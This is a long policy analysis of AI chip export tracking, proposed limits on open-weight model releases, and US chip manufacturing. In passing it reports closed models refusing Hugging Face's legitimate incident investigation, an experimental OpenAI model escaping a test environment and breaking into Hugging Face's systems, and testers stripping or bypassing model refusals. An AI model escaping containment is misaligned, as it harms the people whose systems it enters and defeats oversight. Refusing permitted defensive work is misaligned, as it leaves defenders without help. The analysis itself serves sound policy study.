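On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval that negotiators needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that two other measures would go with it. The AI Overwatch Act would tighten limits on chip sales to China, and the Match Act would do the same for chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law on 5 December. The White House could still seek changes, and both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, though Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

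Even if the Chip Security Act passes, several million advanced chips will already be abroad without a mandatory check. Those chips will matter less each year as newer ones quickly outnumber them. If compute abroad doubled about every 13 months, as the Institute for Progress's figures suggest it does in China, today's chips would provide half of the compute abroad in 13 months and a quarter in 26.

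### What could go wrong with controllable chips?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a back door, a hidden means of outside access. Nvidia denied it. A location check need not give anyone access to a customer's data, and the Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip outside approved places, as CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out. The group is the lobbying counterpart of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. A foreign government might still doubt that an American company would refuse if Washington later asked for more control or access.

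Buyers might turn to other suppliers. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing in untested features could undermine global trust in American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bill to a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, which led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. The article adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

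The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's sales are weaker evidence because they were in China, where Beijing pushes companies to buy Chinese chips. A data centre in Malaysia that disliked location checks would struggle to find enough good alternatives now, since Huawei's output is small and it has eager customers at home. The risk that buyers will switch grows if Chinese factories catch up in the 2030s.

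A remote shut-off would be more dangerous than a location check because it could disable a rival's chips without a missile or saboteur. Spreading chips over many sites gives some protection against missiles, but whoever controlled the shut-off could stop all of them at once. The United States could use it as a powerful threat against any rival that relied on American chips. China doesn't make the chips that American laboratories use, so it could respond in kind only by stealing control of the system. Because American data centres would depend on the same chips, the shut-off would be one of the most valuable targets in the world for Chinese hackers.

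A shut-off would therefore suit the deterrence strategy poorly, even though it might look like the cleanest way to carry out the strategy's threat. Beijing would have strong reason to abandon American chips before anyone could use it, and American companies would have a new vulnerability. Limiting the feature to exported chips would reduce the danger at home, but the large data centres that American companies run abroad would still be exposed.

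### Would tracking keep chips from rogue actors?

Of the rogue actors that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, chip tracking would help most against a pariah state that wanted to train its own models, because the state would have to acquire thousands of chips. If a tracking system covered a million chips abroad, and 1% failed to respond in a given month because of faults or maintenance, inspectors would have to account for 10,000 chips spread over many sites. They would still notice if another 10,000 chips stopped responding in one building.

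A single stolen server with eight chips would probably go unnoticed, and that may be all a terrorist group needs. The group could also rent a server under a false name. The November rule wouldn't catch this, because its checks are meant to identify customers with owners in certain countries and begin at about 750 chips. Cloud companies could ask every customer for identification, but a terrorist can use a front company as easily as a smuggler can.

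Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* also objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. This is a good argument against relying on location alone, but it is less persuasive against using location checks alongside the November rule, which requires data centres to find out who their customers are.

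An American tracking system would also cover only chips subject to American rules. North Korea or Iran could try to buy Huawei's chips instead, so China would have to track its own exports too. The November rule makes China less likely to help, because it puts Chinese companies under the same restrictions as Iranian and North Korean ones.

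## Can the release of open-weight models be restricted?

Chip tracking would probably miss a terrorist group that runs a trained model on one server. How easily the group can get a dangerous model depends on whether the developer publishes the weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for dangerous requests, ban the people who make them and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Anyone can then copy the weights, share them and run them on a private machine.

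Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it. But when the weights are open, anyone can download them, and further training can remove the refusals. In 2023 researchers at the non-profit Palisade Research did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. In 2026, when DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got it to comply without retraining by asking again a few times.

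### What would a ban cover?

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree to prohibit the release of open-weight models above certain capability thresholds, for example, models as good as an expert virologist. They don't want to ban open-weight models in general. Their precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. They worry more about a model's publication than about its theft by another superpower, because terrorists are far more likely than governments to make such weapons.

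States could monitor this ban much more easily than a red line against an intelligence recursion, since a release is public by definition. But punishing the developer afterwards would not undo the release. Suppose each company able to build such a model independently has a 95% chance of obeying the ban for as long as it matters. With three companies, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95³, or 86%. With ten, it falls to 60%. The ban would therefore work best early, while few companies can build such a model.

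### How much could open models help an attacker?

In April 2025 Hendrycks and other researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as working out why an experiment failed. Many of the questions include images, and they are meant to be hard to answer with a web search. Virologists who could use the internet averaged 22% on questions matched to their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

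A closed model had passed the example threshold on this test within weeks of the paper's publication. Open models have since improved so much that some have probably passed it too. A treaty that used the words "expert-level virologist" would have to specify the test and the qualifying score.

Making a virus takes more than answering questions. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from genetic material. About 5% of those with access to AI models completed the main steps, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but the differences were small enough to be chance. These results are reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but they are much weaker evidence about what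 a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

OpenAI tried to measure the danger of an open model directly before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger version as a well-funded attacker might, first to help with biological threats while browsing the web and, separately, on hacking challenges. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. In biology, the altered model was at most slightly better than existing open models, so OpenAI released gpt-oss.

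This is the right kind of test because it measures the model as an attacker could change it. But comparing each release with the open models already available could allow ten releases that each add a little danger and together add a lot, because each release raises the baseline for the next. A fixed threshold avoids this because it doesn't rise with each release.

Open models are now much stronger, and some have hardly any safeguards. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking or in biology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

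AISI has tested models' hacking ability in more detail. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that need more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models against a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed about 11 steps on average, roughly as many as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Each attempt cost an estimated $46, compared with $85 for the closed model. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so a real network would be harder to attack.

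The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

Its successor, GLM-5.3, is more worrying. When software makers fix a security flaw, the fix is often public for a while before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Every attack needed only one click by the victim. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government.

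The evidence is stronger for hacking than for biology because the models have produced working attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues chose a virologist for their example because a biological attack could kill far more people.

### Can developers make open weights safer?

One approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock. In August 2025 researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, AISI and other groups reported training models of 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) on data without documents about dangerous biology. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words, of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods, and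 were no worse at unrelated tasks.

An important gap in the method is that the filtered models could still use the dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. A model that can search the web could also find some of the missing material itself. The models in the experiment were far smaller than the best open models of 2026, which have trillions of parameters and can reason well enough to work out some of what they never read.

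Moonshot tried something similar with hacking in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training but kept general programming data. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The filtered model thus failed twice as often, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

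Filtering probably works less well for hacking than for virology, because finding flaws in software is close to ordinary programming. Moonshot's comparison measures the model as released, but an attacker could train it further on hacking data, which is much easier to find than data on making pathogens.

Developers can also delay release. In August 2026 Z.ai gave selected security companies early access to GLM-5.3 and held back the weights while it finished safety work. By mid-October Epoch AI was ranking the model as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay lasted about two months at most. A delay of that length gives defenders some time to fix flaws, though many organisations take longer to update their software.

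### How long before a closed model's abilities become public?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models trail closed ones by finding how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on an index that combines many tests. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

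Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

| Measured by | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, best Chinese open model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability, best American open model, December 2026 | 6 months |
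| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably understate the gap in practical use. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thought Kimi's previous model did better on benchmarks than in real work and was about six months behind. Closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released. But AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025.

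A small group also needs a machine that can run the model. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup of at least 64 AI chips for running it. Models that fit on one server or one chip score noticeably lower. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. For a group that doesn't want to risk attention by renting computers, the delay is therefore closer to a year than to three months.

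AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to find and fix software flaws with the best closed models before attackers have anything similar. Hospitals and power companies with old software may need years to fix theirs. Biology has no equivalent of a quick software update, since developing a new vaccine and giving it to people usually takes much longer than a few months.

### What could one country's ban achieve?

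Raschka's figures allow a simple estimate of a ban's effect. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, Ergo would not be openly available but Kimi K3.1 Pro still would, so a capability would become public on the same day as it would without a ban. If only Chinese companies stopped publishing, it would become public about three months later. Only a ban in both countries would make a large difference, because the best open models come from these two.

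Washington could instead ban Americans from using Chinese models. This would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service runs partly on Alibaba's Qwen, but not a terrorist in another country who has already downloaded a model. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* concludes that an American ban would do little to reduce the security risks of open models.

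An American ban on release could also make the problem worse. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never afford to develop frontier models and will build on open ones. If American developers withdrew, these users would turn to Chinese models, and Chinese progress probably wouldn't slow. Limits on chip sales may hold back Chinese developers somewhat, but this would delay their open releases rather than end them.

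In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for AI-assisted attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. That seems right for abilities that open models already have, but it isn't an argument against a threshold for abilities they have yet to reach.

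### What does the law say now?

The United States has no general law against publishing model weights, and its export rules mostly don't cover material that anyone can get freely. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule, since abandoned, would have required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models, but even that rule exempted open ones.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check each user's nationality. The department had withdrawn the order by early July, according to a bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce bureau. Anyone could still download open models while the order was in force.

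The administration has considered several measures against Chinese open models, including blacklisting their developers, issuing security warnings and making American companies that host the models liable for harm. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred banning particular models to a general ban. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the administration had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over its open models.

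More recently, officials have discussed requiring American companies to disclose publicly which Chinese models they use. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* describes this as a "name and shame" approach that avoids new restrictions. Disclosure is mainly meant to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and would have almost no effect on misuse.

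**The European Union** allows open release but puts duties on developers of the most capable models. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts by default as a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Smaller open models are exempt from some of the paperwork. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to withdraw a model, but withdrawal doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

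**China** has moved furthest towards formal control of releases, though so far lightly. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of export-controlled technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a model's weights would need an export licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
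- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on some recognised measure, such as performance or use.

At the time, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the Chinese threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that threshold but above the European one. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test could cover many others, since ranking organisations often disagree.

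Under the draft, developers that publish weights would automatically get a licence, and models already in the public domain would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Developers wouldn't need a licence to let foreigners use a model over the internet. But the draft would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing malicious code or escaping from a test environment, unless it is already public.

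The catalogue was still a draft in mid-November, but companies have had to register such exports since the day of the announcement, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Registration hasn't stopped releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within a week, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well above the proposed size limit.

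Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, expects Beijing to monitor open releases rather than obstruct them, but notes that officials could later use the licences to delay or block a release. A comparable automatic licence for imported goods usually takes ten working days. If China decided to stop the release of a particular model, it would already have the legal means to do so, unlike the United States.

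### What would restricting open models cost?

Open models have advantages for their users. A hospital or a bank can run one on its own machines without sending confidential data to an AI company. A business that builds a product on one doesn't have to worry that the developer will change or withdraw it. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to a closed model. Open weights also let outside researchers study how models work, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research.

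Companies most often cite competition when they argue against restrictions. In July 2026 the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies signed a letter opposing them. According to the Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, the letter cited a survey in which nearly half of responding founders used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed a similar letter two days later, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed it too.

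Many of the signatories make money from open models. On the other side, Anthropic and OpenAI face price competition from Chinese models and have reportedly lobbied in private to restrict them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open models could lead to "full AI communism".

Open models can also help defenders. An experimental OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face needed AI to investigate the attack, but the closed models it tried blocked the work, presumably because the material looked like hacking, so it used a Chinese open model. A threshold for hacking ability would have to account for cases like this, because attackers and defenders ask models for much the same things.

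These arguments are strong against a general ban but much weaker against the narrow one that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A customer service company doesn't need a model that can troubleshoot work on dangerous viruses. Vaccine researchers do, but they could use a closed model after an identity check. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should face the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else.

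### Would weights leak anyway?

A ban on release would not cover stolen weights. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, and that the theft could keep China competitive even if its own companies fell behind. A government that stole a model would have reason to keep it to itself, but an employee who believed that everyone should have access to AI might publish one, which would close the gap between open and closed models in a day.

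This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want companies to protect weights against insiders. They suggest limiting access to the few employees who need it, letting companies check the backgrounds of people they hire, and warning companies about staff whom another developer dismissed as a security risk. They also suggest that a company announce, truthfully or not, that its weights contain hidden flaws, so that thieves would be afraid to use them. These measures would not reliably stop a superpower, but they could make a leak to terrorists less likely.

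Distillation is cheaper than stealing a model's weights. A developer sends a leading model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer never gets the weights, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers. In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude. Zhou describes its countermeasures, which include stopping users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning.

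American officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models, and the Treasury secretary said in July that the United States could impose sanctions over this. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) replied that the United States was stigmatising Chinese companies on false pretexts.

Distillation doesn't seem to explain most of the Chinese progress. thezvi thinks it contributed to Kimi K3 but accounted for far from all of the improvement, because much of that came from making the model bigger, and the model's general ability was exactly on the earlier Chinese trend. Stopping distillation would probably widen the gap a little. Stopping it would matter less for pathogens, since a closed model that refuses to discuss them gives the copying developer no answers to train on.

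### Could the United States and China agree on a threshold?

The two governments seem to fear some of the same people. China's commerce ministry, explaining the draft export list, warned of the harm if "non-state actors" got hold of AI that writes malicious code by itself. It also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and of people losing control of it. The same draft would ban the export of some technology for handling pathogens. The ministry's reasoning is similar to that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who argue that neither country gains if terrorists have such tools.

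The draft does not yet do what they propose, though. None of its AI categories concerns virology, and its thresholds for frontier models are based on size and rank rather than danger. A very large model with no knowledge of viruses would need a licence, while a smaller one that could guide someone through making a pathogen might not. In ChinaTalk's view, the thresholds exist mainly to protect Chinese intellectual property.

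A joint threshold would also hurt China more than the United States. Most leading American companies sell access to closed models and would lose little, while Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing their weights, with their government's support. Beijing could reasonably suspect that a broad threshold was meant to protect American companies, especially while Washington considers sanctions on the same Chinese developers. The trade truce is also fragile. In The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026), Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute expects the United States to answer the Chinese draft with restrictions of its own.

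A narrow threshold would be easier to accept. If filtering works for biology at full scale, a Chinese developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from a model and publish the rest, keeping nearly all of its commercial advantage. Moonshot has already adopted a similar rule for hacking, saying that it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But that limit rises whenever a closed model improves, so the rule only keeps open models from being the first to reach a new capability. A threshold meant to keep a capability away from terrorists would have to stay fixed.

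The two governments would then have to agree on a test and on who runs it. They could start in their new AI dialogue, where testing before release is already on the agenda. Each would want to check the other's results, ideally by testing a version of the model altered as an attacker might alter it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Developers could train their models to fail published questions, but keeping the questions secret would require one country to trust the other's examiners. Exchanging detailed biology tests could itself spread dangerous knowledge.

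An agreement between the two would cover the developers of today's best open models. Developers in other countries would also have to join as better algorithms and cheaper chips let them reach the threshold.

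## How much AI chip manufacturing can move home, and how fast?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to subsidise chip factories at home in case an invasion of Taiwan cuts off its chips. They expect an invasion to hurt the West's AI much more than China's, because China has been building its own chip industry. They compare the subsidies to the Manhattan Project, which spent heavily on enriching uranium at Oak Ridge as well as on designing the bomb at Los Alamos. But a chip factory carries out only some of the steps in making an AI chip.

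### How does an AI chip get made?

Engineers first design the processor, which takes software and skilled people but no factory. A foundry then prints the design onto wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch the pattern into the surface. They repeat this for dozens of layers, which takes months. Names such as "4-nanometre" label generations of the process, with smaller numbers for newer ones.

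Memory companies make the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In advanced packaging, a factory mounts the processors and memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring, so they can exchange data quickly. TSMC calls its version CoWoS. Testers then check the finished module, called an accelerator, before it goes into a server.

| Step | Main companies | Where they mostly do it |
|---|---|---|
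| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Broadcom | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Testing | TSMC and Taiwanese contractors | Taiwan |
| Machines | ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Netherlands, United States, Japan |

Micron is American but makes its HBM in Asia. TSMC has more than 90% of its capacity in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC overseas fabs a success*, and about 87% of its staff work there.

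### What would a million accelerators need?

Consider an accelerator with two processors of the largest size. The machines that print the circuits can't make a chip bigger than 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres. A wafer has about 82 times that area, but rectangles don't fill a circle, so only about 60 processors fit. If 70% of them work, a wafer yields 42 good ones, and a million accelerators need

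2,000,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 48,000 wafers a year, or 4,000 a month

The figure would be 5,600 a month if only half the processors worked and 3,100 if 90% did. A million accelerators would fill two one-gigawatt campuses.

TSMC's first plant in Arizona could already print that many. It started at 10,000 wafers a month with a plan for 30,000, according to *TSMC Arizona*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the plant. TSMC doesn't publish the plant's current output, but the plant's revenue allows a rough estimate. 何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元* (in Chinese), reports revenue of just over NT$40 billion, or about $1.25 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. If a 4-nanometre wafer sells for $20,000, that is about 62,500 wafers, or 21,000 a month. The example would use a fifth of that monthly output.

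Other customers want the same wafers, though. Apple expects the site to make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026, and AMD has shipped millions of server processors made there, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026, in Italian). A wafer holds roughly 500 phone-sized chips, so Apple's order could take up to 17,000 wafers a month, or fewer if many of the chips are smaller. The remaining wafers might be enough for about a million accelerators, minus whatever AMD uses.

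Memory requires six times as many wafers as the processors. An accelerator of the type Nvidia sold in 2025 carries eight stacks of 12 memory chips, so making a million accelerators a year requires 96 million memory chips. If a wafer holds 500 chips and 65% of them end up in a working stack, that takes about 295,000 wafers a year, or 25,000 a month. Packaging also uses wafers, because the base that joins processors to memory is usually made on one. About 15 of these bases fit on a wafer, so a million accelerators a year need about 5,600 packaging wafers a month.

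| Step | Wafers a month for a million accelerators | American capacity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 4,000 | roughly 21,000 at TSMC's first Arizona plant, shared with phone and server chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | 25,000 | none |
| Advanced packaging | 5,600 | none at TSMC; some at Intel in New Mexico |

The memory assumptions are rough, but no plausible change to them would alter the comparison. Moving more processor fabrication to Arizona does little to make the supply self-sufficient while memory and packaging stay in Asia.

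### What can American plants make now?

No leading AI accelerator is made wholly in the United States, because they all use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which no American plant makes. TSMC's Arizona plant does make some of the processors. Wccftech's *TSMC's Arizona plant successfully ships first batch* reported in 2025 that a first batch of 20,000 wafers included Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which would go to Taiwan for packaging. According to 何, some AI chips from Arizona still had to go there for packaging in August 2026.

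The plant also brought in only a little over 3% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. It makes 4-nanometre chips, but Nvidia's latest generation, Rubin, uses 3-nanometre processors, which have to be made in Taiwan until the second Arizona plant opens.

That plant's building is finished, and TSMC is installing the machines. In January 2026 the company moved the start of production up from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for an earlier date (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production*, 2026). In October it narrowed that to the third quarter (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026). A third plant, for 2-nanometre chips, should start getting its machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026) and begin production around 2029.

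TSMC plans to build ten fabrication plants, two packaging plants and a research centre, at a total cost of $265 billion. President Trump put the cost at $365 billion when he broke ground on the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, but a TSMC spokesperson said the planned investment hadn't changed, according to The Straits Times' *Trump touts TSMC investment in US chip plant to support AI boom*. TSMC has no firm schedule for the latest $100 billion, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that the timing would depend on the market and customers' demand (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*). The company eventually aims to make at least 100,000 wafers a month in Arizona, and to make 30% of its 2-nanometre and more advanced chips there, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*. On the assumptions above, 100,000 wafers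 a month would yield enough processors for about 25 million accelerators a year.

Intel and Samsung are the only other companies trying to make such advanced processors in the United States. Intel began volume production of its most advanced process, called 18A, in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own PC and server processors. Samsung announced a plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and meant to open it in 2024, but had too few customers and postponed it to 2026. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make chips there for Tesla's cars and robots. Elon Musk has also proposed a chip complex, Terafab, where he aims to start volume production in the second half of 2028, though Observer reports that he acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the date.

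Customers also can't move quickly from an established foundry to a new one. They have to learn the new process, make test chips and prepare production. Asked in July about competition from Samsung and Intel, Wei said this takes about five years. He has an interest in customers believing that, but Samsung's trouble in Taylor suggests he is broadly right.

Memory and packaging are further behind. Micron expects its first new memory plant in Idaho to produce wafers from mid-2027 and plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States later. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana to stack HBM and aims to open it in 2028, but the memory chips in the stacks would still come from South Korea.

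TSMC has begun building its first packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building another nearby, which Wei expected to be ready in 2027 or 2028, according to Particle News' *TSMC Arizona Produces First Nvidia Blackwell Wafer*. Intel may be able to help sooner, because it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico with a competing method. Wei welcomed the competition, saying TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

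A supply chain entirely on American soil is unlikely before about 2028, and would be small at first. For some years after that, it would make older generations of chips than Taiwan does.

### Why does it take so long?

TSMC's Wei said in *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. A plant that broke ground in December 2026 would reach full output between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If an intelligence recursion began around then, only the American plants that companies are already equipping could matter.

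The first Arizona plant fits Wei's estimate. TSMC announced it in May 2020 as a $12 billion project. In 2023 the company postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the machines, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. The delay turned out to be short, and volume production began in late 2024.

Staffing will get harder as the site grows. TSMC employs more than 3,500 people in Arizona, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The first three plants should eventually employ 6,000, and the latest expansion is expected to add more than 10,000, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2023 that the United States would be short of about 67,000 chip technicians, engineers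 and computer scientists by 2030. The association lobbies for training money and visas, so it has a reason to choose a high estimate, but TSMC's delay shows that the shortage exists.

TSMC also starts new processes in Taiwan, because the factory has to work closely with the research teams. It began making 3-nanometre chips there in late 2022 and will begin in Arizona almost five years later. The gap should be three to four years for 2-nanometre chips, which Arizona is due to start making in 2029. By then, TSMC expects to have been making the next generation in Taiwan for about a year.

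### How much more do American chips cost?

Constructing a chip plant, excluding the machines inside it, costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, TSMC's chief financial officer told CNBC in an interview that RecentlyHeard's *TSMC Is Accelerating Arizona Fab Buildout To Capitalize On AI Demand* (2026) reproduces. The machines make up most of a plant's total cost, and their price is about the same anywhere. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of building and equipping one 2-nanometre plant at $25 billion to $35 billion.

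Running costs differ less. Before production began, TechPowerUp's *TSMC Arizona Plant Operations Will Reportedly Cost 30% More Than Taiwan Sites* reported a forecast that the Arizona plant would cost about 30% more to run than TSMC's sites in Taiwan, partly because it has to import materials from there. TrendForce (2025) cited analysts who thought TSMC could raise prices at its American plants by more than 10%.

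These premiums hardly matter for AI chips. In the example above, each accelerator uses about a twenty-first of a processor wafer, or about $950 worth if the wafer costs $20,000. Making the wafer 30% more expensive would add less than $300 to a product that might sell for $30,000, or about 1%. The premium would matter more to a phone maker earning a thin margin on a cheap handset.

TSMC can also afford the cost. It expects new overseas plants to reduce its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 later. That margin was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, the Arizona plant made a profit of nearly NT$19 billion on revenue of NT$40 billion. This is a little under half, compared with a little over half for the whole company, although the plant probably doesn't bear much of TSMC's research spending.

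The cost objection to making AI chips at home is weaker than it looks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that subsidies can cover the extra cost, which seems true. But money hasn't been the main obstacle, and subsidies can't produce a trained workforce or a proven manufacturing process in two years.

### What have subsidies, tariffs and the Intel stake done?

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for grants to chip plants and gave companies a tax credit worth 25% of what they spent building and equipping them. The Commerce Department awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC, $6.2 billion to Micron and $4.7 billion to Samsung, with smaller sums for SK Hynix's and Amkor's packaging plants. TSMC could also borrow up to $5 billion.

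The TSMC grant covered about a tenth of the $65 billion the company then planned to spend. The tax credit is probably worth more. Congress raised it to 35% in July 2025, so a $30 billion plant would receive $10.5 billion if all the spending on it qualified. As enacted in 2025, the credit applies only to plants whose construction begins before the end of 2026, which may help explain why several companies have hurried to break ground.

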